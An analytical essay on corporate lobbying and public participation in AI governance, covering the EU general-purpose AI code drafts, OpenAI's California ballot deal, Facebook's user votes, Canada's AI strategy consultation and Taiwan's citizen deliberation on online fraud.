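Unequal access doesn't prove that anyone used it to change the text. Proving that requires comparing what a company asked for with what the drafters then did. The campaigners had the lobby papers they needed to try this for the changes between the second draft (December 2024) and the third (March 2025).

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Known request |
|---|---|---|---|
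| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | On a list of other risks "for potential consideration" | Google and Microsoft asked for this move, in identical wording |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Google and Microsoft objected to having to prove compliance |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | General industry opposition |

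The discrimination change is the strongest evidence of influence in the case, because two companies asked for something specific and the next draft contained it. Corporate Europe Observatory also infers from the identical wording that Google and Microsoft coordinated, which seems likely, though both could have copied a trade association.

The evidence is incomplete, however. The leaked papers were addressed to EU member states, whose representatives met the chairs, but nobody has documented how the request got from the member states to the chairs. The second draft had already created an optional tier of risks, so the companies were asking the chairs to move one risk into it.

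Most importantly, the chairs may have had a legal reason. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination arguably doesn't fit that definition, because a less advanced model that sorts job applications can discriminate too. The Center for Democracy and Technology rejects this reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argues that advanced models will underlie a wide range of applications and therefore amplify existing risks, and that the Act itself acknowledges international approaches that count harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. Both readings seem arguable, so a drafter could have chosen the narrower one without any influence from Google.

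So the companies probably contributed to the change, but outsiders can't tell whether the chairs would have made it anyway. The chairs say in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they focused primarily on streamlining the structure, clarifying, adding essential details and simplifying. That doesn't settle the question, because making a compulsory check optional is more than a simplification.

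In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified, and that providers could decline to tell European firms building on their models about optional risks the providers had not selected. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), members of the European Parliament objected that the drafts were rewriting a law legislators had already agreed, and called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move".

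The copyright changes are harder to trace to one request, because the whole industry wanted similar changes. Publishers and authors also had money at stake, since they want payment or control when developers train on their books. The dispute was therefore partly between two organised interests, and weakening the text was a loss for one of them and perhaps for the public.

The political climate may also have influenced the third draft. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president warned that European regulation could kill AI, and Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the code a week before. Virkkunen may have been responding to them or to the US government, or following the Commission's own plan to cut regulation. A US government letter opposing the code arrived in April,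 too late to have influenced the third draft.

Providers could also gain leverage by refusing to sign. Several large ones had said they would not sign the second draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the Commission did not want a code without signatures. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz, a senior Commission official until that year, and Oueslati (2025) argue that officials had made the number of Big Tech signatures the measure of success, which let companies trade their signatures for weaker text. They also allege that, near the end of the drafting, a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. If so, nobody else knew what changed at that stage or could object to it.

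The Commission published the final code in July 2025. By early 2026, 24 providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, but it had announced that decision in February 2025, months before the final text was published, so its refusal is weak evidence that the final code still placed real demands on companies.

### OpenAI and the California ballot measure

In California, citizens and organisations can put a proposed law to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, each planned a measure on children's use of AI chatbots. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from some AI systems. Under the terms of both measures, only the one with more votes would take effect if both passed.

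Under a rule like this, a mild measure can cancel a strict one that most voters approved. Suppose 60 percent vote for the strict measure and 62 percent for the mild one, with many parents voting for both because both promise to protect children. Only the mild one would become law. OpenAI may have had other reasons for its proposal, but having it on the ballot would have given Common Sense Media a good reason to compromise.

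On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote the text. The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages and prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children and the sharing of their data without parental consent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). OpenAI was to contribute at least $10 million, according to unnamed sources cited in The Gentle Light's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Reach Compromise on California Child-Safety Ballot Measure*, and the compromise dropped some of Common Sense Media's original provisions. The $10 million figure needs better confirmation.

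Industry influence is easier to establish in California than in Brussels, because OpenAI was openly a party to the deal. It is less clear whether the deal was bad. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, some online safety groups said it would shield tech companies from accountability. Common Sense Media evidently thought the joint measure was worth having, and compromising with a company that can fund a rival campaign may protect more children than losing a vote.

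The sponsors sought allies through a Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child safety groups for support. More seriously, a number of people involved did not know that OpenAI was funding the coalition, according to a San Francisco Standard investigation summarised in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. What happened next is less certain because the only account comes from a Wikipedia article, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. It says that the sponsors put the ballot measure on hold after meeting opponents in February and turned to the state legislature instead. It also says that the coalition asked groups to endorse its list of priorities in March, and that at least two left after learning about OpenAI's funding.

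These organisations were real and held the views they expressed, unlike the invented commenters in the net neutrality case. But a legislator gives weight to a child safety group because it seems independent of the industry, and these groups didn't know whom they were lending that reputation to. Some would presumably have joined even if they had known, but the two that left would not have.

### Counting capture in news articles

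In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted such tactics into 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who take industry jobs), market influence, evading the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, made up of 25 that experts had collected and 75 Reuters reports published around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act.

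They found 249 instances, and 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles. Complaints about red tape came second, appearing in 15.

Identifying these mechanisms took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped instances they could not agree on, which made the labelling more careful but doesn't show that another team would choose the same labels. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles but 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The Reuters search kept only headlines with certain words, such as "openai", "musk" and "antitrust", which favours stories about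 companies in trouble or making demands.

A deeper problem is that the count mostly records attempts at capture, whether or not they succeed. Birhane and colleagues borrow a definition in which capture happens when agencies "consistently adopt regulatory policies" that the regulated companies favour. Most of the mechanisms they count are things companies do to try to achieve this, such as lobbying, exaggerating what AI can do, or complaining about unfair rules, which the researchers label "playing victim". A company that lobbied and lost would add as much to the total as one that won. The researchers say they make no causal claim and do not measure how much capture occurs. This evidence is not enough to support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

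Applied to the EU code, the list could miss the access that mattered most and record a complaint that may have changed nothing. Google's complaint about being outnumbered would probably count as playing victim. The provider workshops might not count at all, because the category for involvement in rulemaking covers only involvement without a legal mandate, and the category for private meetings covers contacts outside regulated channels. The Act gave the providers a mandate, and the Commission announced the workshops on its website.

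Other definitions of capture don't do much better. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that industry generally acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". The EU code does not clearly fit this definition, since it sets out duties that several companies fought. The same paper cites a much broader definition from Ernesto Dal Bó, which counts any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would also cover the writers and publishers, and any charity whose letter changed a clause. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that capture need not be corrupt, and that lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry also have positions that AI threatens.

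It seems more useful to keep disproportionate influence as the test and to require evidence of both a change and its cause. The discrimination clause probably meets that standard. The list of mechanisms is still a good guide to where to look. For example, Virkkunen's promise about burdens fits "government adopting industry framing" quite well.

### Do the drafters need the developers?

The usual defence of privileged access is that developers know things the drafters need to know. Birhane and colleagues list the claim that lawmakers misunderstand technology among the narratives used to justify capture. The claim can serve a company's interests and still be true, and a drafter who misunderstands the technology could write a bad rule, such as one requiring a test that nobody can run.

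Much of the expertise in AI is inside companies. By 2020, 70 percent of new PhD graduates in AI-related fields at US and Canadian universities went into industry, up from 21 percent in 2004, according to Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), in *Irresponsible AI*. The share of papers with a Big Tech author at two leading conferences rose from 13 percent in 2008/09 to 47 percent in 2018/19. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues see this as a form of influence in itself, since companies that hire experts also affect what they study. But a regulator who refused to talk to industry would lose access to much of the field's expertise.

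But the defence covers only some questions. A developer knows best how long a safety test takes, what it costs, and whether the results are reliable. It has no special authority on whether illegal discrimination is serious enough to make testing for it compulsory. People who have lost a job or a benefit because of a biased system, and the organisations that represent them, know things relevant to that question that the developer doesn't. The providers also disagreed among themselves. Hugging Face, which was also on the list for the workshops, had objected to the selection of compulsory risks since the first draft, and wanted companies to be able to concentrate on more immediate concerns (Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* sets out its comments).

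The drafters could have let providers meet the chairs alone to explain what is technically possible, but had them make their case about priorities in front of everyone else. The two are not always easy to separate, because a provider that calls a measure infeasible may mean that it is expensive, but someone in the room could at least point that out.

### Which remedies would help

Equal access to meetings is the obvious remedy, and the timing of meetings matters more than their number. One workshop for civil society before the first draft would have been as useful as several after the third. The chairs can't have a meaningful discussion with 350 organisations, so the organisations would have to choose representatives, and smaller groups could lose out again. The organisations would also need to know who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a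 full list of participants, did not get one, and wrote down the names she saw on screen.

Equal formal access can also drive companies towards informal meetings, so a contact log is necessary. The AI Office promised all participants high-level minutes of the provider workshops, but sources told the campaigners that these never arrived. The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so even if the minutes had arrived, they could not have linked a request to a company. A useful log would name the company and the request, and would include meetings with member states, which received the Google and Microsoft papers. It would show only who asked for what, and companies could still keep genuine trade secrets out of it.

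Publishing the text with every change marked (a "redline") shows how it was revised. The Commission published each draft, so participants could make their own comparison, but they lacked an explanation for each change. If the chairs had written that they moved discrimination because of the Act's definition, CDT could have answered that argument, and a court or parliamentary committee could have judged it. Drafters can give a respectable reason for a change they made under pressure, but they then have to defend it, and a bad reason is easier to attack than a claim to have simplified the text. OpenAI similarly gave reasons, after its 2025 survey, for not adopting certain proposals.

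Outsiders can also find gaps between the code and the Act without knowing who lobbied whom. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempts developers from keeping some information on energy use that the Act requires. Such an inquiry comes late, though, when companies have already organised their compliance around the code.

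None of these measures removes the companies' threat not to sign. The Commission can counter it with a credible alternative, since it can issue common rules of its own if there is no adequate code. Nemitz and Oueslati add that it could give the code general validity without the companies' signatures, even in a stricter version. If the Commission had said so at the start, refusing to sign would have given the companies much less leverage. But the Commission would have had to be willing to follow through while the US government was threatening tariffs.

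Civil society groups also need money to use the access they get. Many relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. The third draft came out on 11 March, about three weeks late, and comments were due by 30 March. A company can assign a whole legal team to a document for those 19 days. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Public funding could not match that, but a small fraction of that amount could pay a few specialists to read each draft closely.

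The source of a group's funding matters as much as the amount. The California coalition shows what can go wrong when a company funds the groups that are supposed to check its proposals. Governments also have interests, and the Commission wanted the code to succeed, so an independent body should distribute the money under published criteria, before anyone knows which side a group will take. When a company does fund a campaign, the first email to potential supporters should name the company.

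## Facebook's user vote and Canada's AI consultation: taking part without influence

A process can be open to everyone and still have no power to change a decision. Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook (now Meta) let all its users vote on its terms of service and privacy policy, but the result was binding only if turnout reached a threshold that no vote came near. In 2025, the Canadian government invited the whole country to comment on its next AI strategy, but promised only to take the comments into account. Neither process set rules for how an AI model should behave, but both left a public record of what people asked for and what the organisers did next.

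### A vote that needed 300 million people

Facebook put a proposed change to a user vote if it drew 7,000 comments, according to a letter from the privacy group EPIC. The result was binding if at least 30 percent of users took part, and otherwise it was advisory.

| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 200 million | 0.3% | 60 million |
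| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Over 1 billion | Under 0.07% | Over 300 million |

In December 2012, 589,141 people, or 88 percent of those who voted, wanted to keep Facebook's existing governance documents. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) announced that Facebook would adopt the new ones anyway, since less than one percent of users had taken part. Turnout was actually less than a tenth of one percent. For the result to bind Facebook, about 450 times as many people had to vote, or some 43 million a day for a week.

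The 2009 vote had also fallen far short of the threshold, but about three-quarters of voters chose the new documents that Facebook had proposed. Facebook said it would treat the result as valid anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012, when the voters disagreed with Facebook, the company applied the threshold, and Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reports that it did not follow their choice.

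The turnout threshold also became harder to reach as Facebook grew. About as many people voted in December 2012 as in 2009, but the number required had risen fivefold. Meanwhile, it became easier to force a vote, which took comments from one user in 29,000 in 2009 but only one in 143,000 by the end of 2012, according to eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies*. Users could therefore trigger votes easily, but winning one was practically impossible. Facebook had anticipated this problem. After the first vote, it said it would consider lowering the 30 percent threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, but the threshold was unchanged three years later.

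### Why Facebook abolished the vote

The December 2012 vote was the last, because the new documents abolished voting. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012) argued that the comment threshold had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. He also wrote that Facebook had reviewed the process because it was now a listed company with over a billion users, accountable to regulators around the world.

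The complaint about comments seems fair, since anyone who wanted a vote had a reason to post something, however empty, and to get friends to do the same. But Facebook could have fixed that by changing what triggered a vote. The point about regulators is weaker, because regulators check whether a privacy policy is legal, not whether users would prefer a different one.

A much lower threshold would have let a small organised group decide for everyone. At 0.05 percent, 500,000 people could have set the privacy rules for a billion. The voters had also selected themselves, so the 88 percent result is weak evidence of what users in general wanted. Facebook could have found out by polling a random sample of its users.

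The ballot was also crude. The Daily Dot reported that users chose between two complete versions of the documents. Someone who liked the new message filters but wanted to keep the vote could not vote for both. The new version also allowed Facebook, which had bought Instagram that April, to share user data with affiliates. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* describes loud criticism of the data-sharing proposal.

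Facebook kept a seven-day comment period and added webcasts and a form for sending questions to its chief privacy officer. The comments may have achieved more than the votes, none of which had forced even minor changes. Schrage says the comments, along with discussions with regulators, led Facebook to clarify its wording on affiliates and privacy controls. These were small changes to a policy that Facebook adopted over the voters' objections.

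ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that researchers had called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre". That was a harsh judgement on a first attempt, when nobody knew what the turnout would be. By December 2012, Facebook had the results of two earlier votes, and it must have known that the ballot could not bind it.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

Canada's consultation was not binding, so it had no threshold. The federal industry department (ISED) took comments throughout October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports over 11,300 respondents, the most in the department's history. They gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, so the average respondent answered fewer than six.

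ISED knows little about who the respondents were. Only 1,860 gave the sector they worked in, and 35 percent of those were in technology. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* presents this figure as part of the "representation across several industries" without mentioning that five in six respondents had not named a sector. About 3,100 gave an age group or a location. Four percent of those who gave an age were under 25, and 7.6 percent of those who gave a location were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live.

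Fourteen of the questions in Canada's consultation were about research, adoption, commercialisation and helping companies grow, and three were about safety and public trust. One asked what support would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium". Respondents could ask for regulation under the safety questions, and many did, but no question asked where Canada should not use AI.

A task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports alongside the public consultation. Going by the experts' titles in ISED's list, about a dozen of the experts worked for companies or investment firms, one came from a trade union and one from a First Nations technology organisation. The group on safety and trust included Joelle Pineau of Cohere, the AI company that also took part in Stanford's industry-wide forum.

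The task force at first had no Black members. According to Scassa in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the government hurriedly added a Black law student after a large group of Black scholars complained. Although it had a seat on the task force, the union CUPE (2025) wrote to the minister to object that the short timetable kept marginalised communities from taking part properly.

### The boycott and the rival consultation

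Other groups refused to take part. Amnesty International's Canadian sections, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA) and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter, which BCCLA published as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. They wanted the deadline moved to February 2, 2026, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. They called the consultation "a facade for manufacturing consent" and said they would run their own.

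The government did not extend the public deadline. The task force's reports were due within about a month but did not appear until February. The strategy, due by the end of 2025, came out on June 4, 2026, four months after the deadline the groups had asked for. With hindsight, the government could have given the groups the extra time without losing anything.

The rival People's Consultation on AI ran from January to March 23, 2026, with guides for people who knew little about AI and for local groups holding their own discussions. It received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. The organisers sent them to the prime minister and two other ministers on March 30. In their covering email, which Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list, they said the open letter had 275 signatories by then and asked the government to acknowledge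 receipt "if possible".

That spring, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the strategy was "ready to go", so the submissions probably came too late to change much. The boycott denied the government some legitimacy, but it also kept the views of many human rights specialists out of the data officials were analysing. It is unclear whether they would have achieved more by answering a survey they considered biased.

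The government came closest to replying when journalists asked about the results. Solomon's office pointed to the published summary and data. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* paraphrases the office as saying that the government "continues to strengthen engagement with underrepresented groups and regions". The office did not explain how it had weighted the responses.

### An AI-written summary

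ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages, and the models generated some of the text in the published summary. ISED describes the outcome as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

ISED's main evidence of accuracy is that the system put at least 90 percent of answers in the right category, which could still leave up to about 6,500 in the wrong one. More importantly, an overall rate barely reflects errors on rare concerns. If 300 answers raised a problem that affects only wheelchair users and the system missed half of them, those 150 errors would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. AI summaries also tend to lose minority views, though ISED did consult outside researchers, who suggested a way to look for them.

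The summary gives no figures for how many people held each view, so BetaKit counted keywords in the published answers. Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 percent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 percent. The method is rough because it counts "privacy" as a concern about harm even if the writer thinks privacy rules go too far. Still, harms came up about as often as economic benefits, which is striking because more than half the questions were about research and business.

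The experts' reports went through the same process. The law professor Michael Geist had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise all 32 and compared the results with the official version. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) found that the government had softened the experts' warnings and hidden their disagreements. For example, some experts wanted regulation quickly while others thought broad rules would hurt Canadian firms, but the official summary presents trust as an agreed goal. An AI summary is an imperfect check on another AI summary, but readers can compare Geist's findings with the reports themselves.

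Scassa, a colleague of Geist's, noticed a similar change within the official summary. The early pages mention calls for "strict regulation" and penalties, while the conclusion reports a "general consensus" on transparency, audits and certification. She calls this a convenient consensus around the direction the government was probably already taking. She is mostly right, though she overlooks that the conclusion's passage on security also mentions strict liability laws.

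Both critics could make their case only because ISED had published the expert reports and the raw answers. Scassa credits the department for this and thinks it should be standard practice.

### What the strategy took up

Solomon writes in his foreword to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". Several measures do match what respondents asked for.

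| Respondents' request | Measure in the strategy |
|---|---|
| A national AI literacy strategy | Free entry-level training for all Canadians |
| Certification based on risk | A "Canada Trusted AI" certification programme |
| Stronger privacy protection | A new consumer privacy law |
| Clear disclosure of AI use | Work on transparency, including watermarks on AI-generated content |
| Consent and payment for creators whose work trains AI | $50 million to help creators use AI "on their own terms" |

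The last row is a poor match, because money for using AI tools doesn't give writers any control over who trains on their books.

The other rows don't prove influence either. Privacy and literacy are popular causes, and the government might have acted on them without asking anyone. A measure it had opposed or never considered before October 2025 would be better evidence, but it is hard to identify one. The government did not change its approach on the central question. ISED's summary says that respondents urged a "cautious" approach, but the strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 percent by 2034. CUPE said the strategy did too little to protect workers, according to Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy*.

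The strategy also gave little detail about regulation, as BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* noted the day it was released. Some detail followed within weeks, and by late July the government had introduced a privacy bill and an online safety bill that would require some chatbots to protect children. On July 23, it opened a consultation on AI transparency (Government of Canada, 2026). This consultation was narrower than the earlier one, came with a discussion paper and gave people two months instead of one. Officials may have learned from the complaints, although they didn't say so.

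### Shallow participation without bad faith

Research on AI companies suggests that Facebook and the Canadian government may have meant to listen, even though the public had little influence. For *Going public* (2023), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry workers and outside experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees generally believed in it and thought it helped make AI good for society, but they also described why it was usually limited.

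Groves and colleagues concluded that companies' participation work was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. One reason was that participation takes a lot of money and staff time. The work was also scattered within companies, so one team might run a workshop without any other team building on the result. Some interviewees worried about exploiting the people they consulted, and companies had no incentive to be open about what they were doing. A general-purpose model also has no clear context of use, which makes it hard to know whom to ask or about what.

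The explanation fits what happened elsewhere, though it rests on only twelve interviews, and people who like their employer may prefer to blame the budget. Public input can change nothing even when everyone involved is sincere. A researcher can persuade a lab to pay for a survey without having authority over the product. If the results arrive after the launch date has been set, acting on them means delaying the release, which the researcher's manager has no reason to want.

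Speed had a similar effect in Canada. A government that wants a strategy within three months has time to collect opinions but not to ask people afterwards about the trade-offs between them. The deadline also makes it tempting to have a language model read the responses.

### An evidence test for participation washing

A sponsor can mean well and still give participants no influence, so it makes more sense to judge a process by its record than by the sponsor's motives. Four questions about that record can be answered mostly from public documents.

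| Question | Facebook, December 2012 | Canada, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision still open? | Formally, but the threshold was out of reach | The measures were, but faster adoption was already the goal |
| Had the sponsor committed itself to respond? | Only above 30 percent turnout | Only to consider the input |
| Did any result cost the sponsor something? | No sign of it beyond clearer wording | Unclear |
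| Can outsiders trace what the sponsor did with the input? | Partly: an outside auditor confirmed the count | From the answers to the summary, but much less easily to the strategy |

The third question is the most revealing, because a sponsor that accepts only what it already wanted gives up nothing. But a single refusal is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere sponsor gives way in half of its disagreements with the public and an insincere one never does. The insincere sponsor is then twice as likely as the sincere one to refuse in any one disagreement, and 32 times as likely to refuse in five in a row (1 ÷ 0.5⁵). A sponsor's record over several years is therefore better evidence than one consultation. Some refusals are justified, so the reasons matter as well as the number. A sponsor that already agrees with the public can't be judged on this question.

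The easiest problem to fix is the difficulty of tracing how public input affected decisions. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI reported which proposals it had adopted, deferred or refused. Canada reported what participants said better than most sponsors do, by publishing the raw answers, but it has yet to list each major request with the government's decision and the reason for it.

On this test, the charge of participation washing fits Facebook's last vote fairly well. Facebook was open about the 30 percent rule, but it held a vote that it had every reason to think could not count. Canada's case is less clear. The government never offered a vote, and it may well have taken ideas from the public. But it overstated the consensus and how closely its strategy followed what people had told it.

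### When advice is enough

Advisory processes can also be legitimate. An elected government shouldn't be bound by 11,300 self-selected respondents, especially when so many of those who named a sector worked in technology. The privacy bill needs Parliament's approval, and voters can remove the government. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that the purpose is to "get a pulse of some of the priorities in Canada". That is a reasonable aim, and it corresponds to the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

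An AI company has a weaker claim to the final say, since users can't vote out its managers. But advice can still improve its rules, because the company may act on a good point its staff hadn't thought of.

Critics who dismiss everything short of a binding vote also give sponsors a reason to withhold data. Canada's government published its consultation data, so Geist and BetaKit could check its summary and criticize it in detail. If it had published only a press release, they would have had nothing to check. If critics call both approaches a sham, the next sponsor may decide that a press release is safer.

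## Taiwan's citizen deliberation and the tests of a credible process

In March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon discussing how to protect the integrity of online information. By the end of July, a new law against fraudulent advertising on online platforms was in force. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, sums up the sequence as "from broad listening to law in two months" (Tang's talks are in a public archive of transcripts). Official records and news reports confirm both events but give little reason to think that the deliberation caused the law. The case is therefore weak evidence that Taiwan had what Facebook and Canada lacked, a public process that led to a law.

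### An afternoon in 44 groups

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned the event from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which ran it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It used Deliberative Polling, the same method as Meta's forums. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* gives the fullest account. The organisers used 111, a number reserved for government messages, to text 200,000 random mobile numbers, and received 1,760 valid replies. They chose participants from these to match the population on gender, age and region. They also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals directly, through companies and online networks.

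The university's team wrote a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and seven scholars advised on it. On March 23, participants watched two short videos and talked online in groups of about ten. Twelve groups consisted of digital practitioners and 32 of other citizens. Each group proposed two questions for a panel of eight experts. In all, 436 people completed the surveys before and after the event.

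The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with some of the proposals afterwards, and the change in percentage points.

| Proposal | Agreed afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3 | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 86.2 | −1.0 |
| Large fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5 | −4.4 |
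| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has corrected them | 83.5 | −6.9 |
| Platforms should detect and label AI-generated posts | 88.4 | −4.4 |
| Platforms' generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 90.1 | −2.7 |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6 | −27.5 |

The first topic was whether self-regulation by platforms or government supervision was better, and the survey didn't settle it. Participants rated the two separately. 85.3 percent agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86.2 percent agreed that the government should, so at least 71.5 percent agreed with both. The ministry's short summary of the results mentions only the platforms' 85 percent. So does Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), an entry in an online collection of participation cases,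 which describes the figure as support for stronger self-regulation. Someone who read only these summaries would not learn that government responsibility had just as much support.

Most of the changes were small, and the ministry reports no control group, so some of them might have happened without the event. The drop in support for disclosing algorithms, which is the change that suits the platforms best, is too large to dismiss that way. The ministry doesn't explain it. The experts may have warned that disclosure would help scammers avoid detection, which is a good argument.

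Participants became more optimistic about AI, as they did in Meta's forums. But the share who saw a negative impact on daily life also rose, from 16 to 35 percent, so the event doesn't seem to have simply promoted AI. Their trust in the ministry rose nine points, to 68 percent.

### Did the deliberation lead to the fraud law?

Tang gives a much simpler account of the results. In one talk, Tang says three ideas survived the final vote, more than 85 percent of participants were happy with the package and the rest could live with it, and "so, it became law". In another, Tang describes a package that would make social media companies liable for the full amount lost to a scam and slow connections to their videos.

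The ministry's report doesn't mention a vote on any package. Its list of proposals doesn't include liability for victims' losses, slower connections or anything about advertising. Tang may be combining several ratings of around 85 percent with ideas from the small groups. Some groups asked whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules, which is close to the idea of liability, but the ministry doesn't report how many people supported that idea.

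The government had also started to act before it consulted citizens. The Taipei Times (2023) reported in October that platforms had 24 hours to remove a suspected fraudulent investment advertisement after the police notified them, or face a fine of NT$120,000. The liability rule may also predate the deliberation. A transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, attributes the rule to an amendment of an existing law, whereas the 2024 fraud law was new.

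Two weeks before the deliberation, Tang was already urging legislators to pass amendments to the Electronic Signature Act that would make impersonation harder (Taipei Times, 2024). By Tang's own timeline, those amendments passed in May, and they are the only change that fits the claim that a law passed within two months.

The fraud law took longer. The cabinet approved the draft on May 9 (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024), and the legislature passed it on July 12, nearly four months after the deliberation (Chung, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, 2024).

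The ministry itself says only that the public's feedback "aligns with" the draft. The part of the draft that best matches the feedback is a requirement to disclose deepfakes of people in advertisements, since participants strongly supported labelling AI-generated content. In a later statement, *全民反詐打擊詐騙 共築信任社會* (2024), the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, says it assigned the interior ministry and other ministries to get the law passed.

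So the government had probably settled on regulating fraudulent advertisements before March 23, though not necessarily on every detail. The cabinet had 47 days after the deliberation to change the draft. Politicians may also have found it easier to pass the law knowing that a cross-section of the public wanted tough rules. But there is no documented case of participants changing a clause or making the government accept something it had opposed, so Taiwan does no better than Canada on the most revealing question in the evidence test for participation washing.

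Platforms had more chances than citizens to comment on the details. The Ministry of Digital Affairs says it spoke to platform operators several times while drafting the law, and on April 17 it met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These discussions gave the companies an opportunity for special-interest capture, but the law still had some force. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million in May 2025 for twice failing to disclose who had made and paid for advertisements.

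How well the law works is less certain. Tang says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025 and that users no longer see such advertisements. Yet from May 2025 the Taipei city government was sending Meta notices every day or two to remove fraudulent advertisements, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) also reports Meta's figure of 10.9 million scam advertisements removed since March 2024. That figure can't show a decline, because it would rise if Meta got better at finding scams or if there were more of them.

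### How much this says about AI behaviour rules

Taiwan's law on advertisements was an easier case than a rule for AI behaviour. Officials can identify a fraudulent advertisement, order its removal and fine the platform, while a rule for AI behaviour covers millions of private answers. Hardly anyone defends scams, so participants didn't have to resolve the kind of disagreement that erotica or political persuasion provokes. Taiwan's legislature can also force a platform to comply, whereas an AI company that consults the public usually decides for itself whether to act on the results.

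Some of the proposals concerned how models should behave. Participants supported diverse sources for generative AI, and 88 percent wanted the government's AI evaluation centre to test whether language models met standards of information integrity. According to Participedia, the event's stated purpose was to improve evaluation standards.

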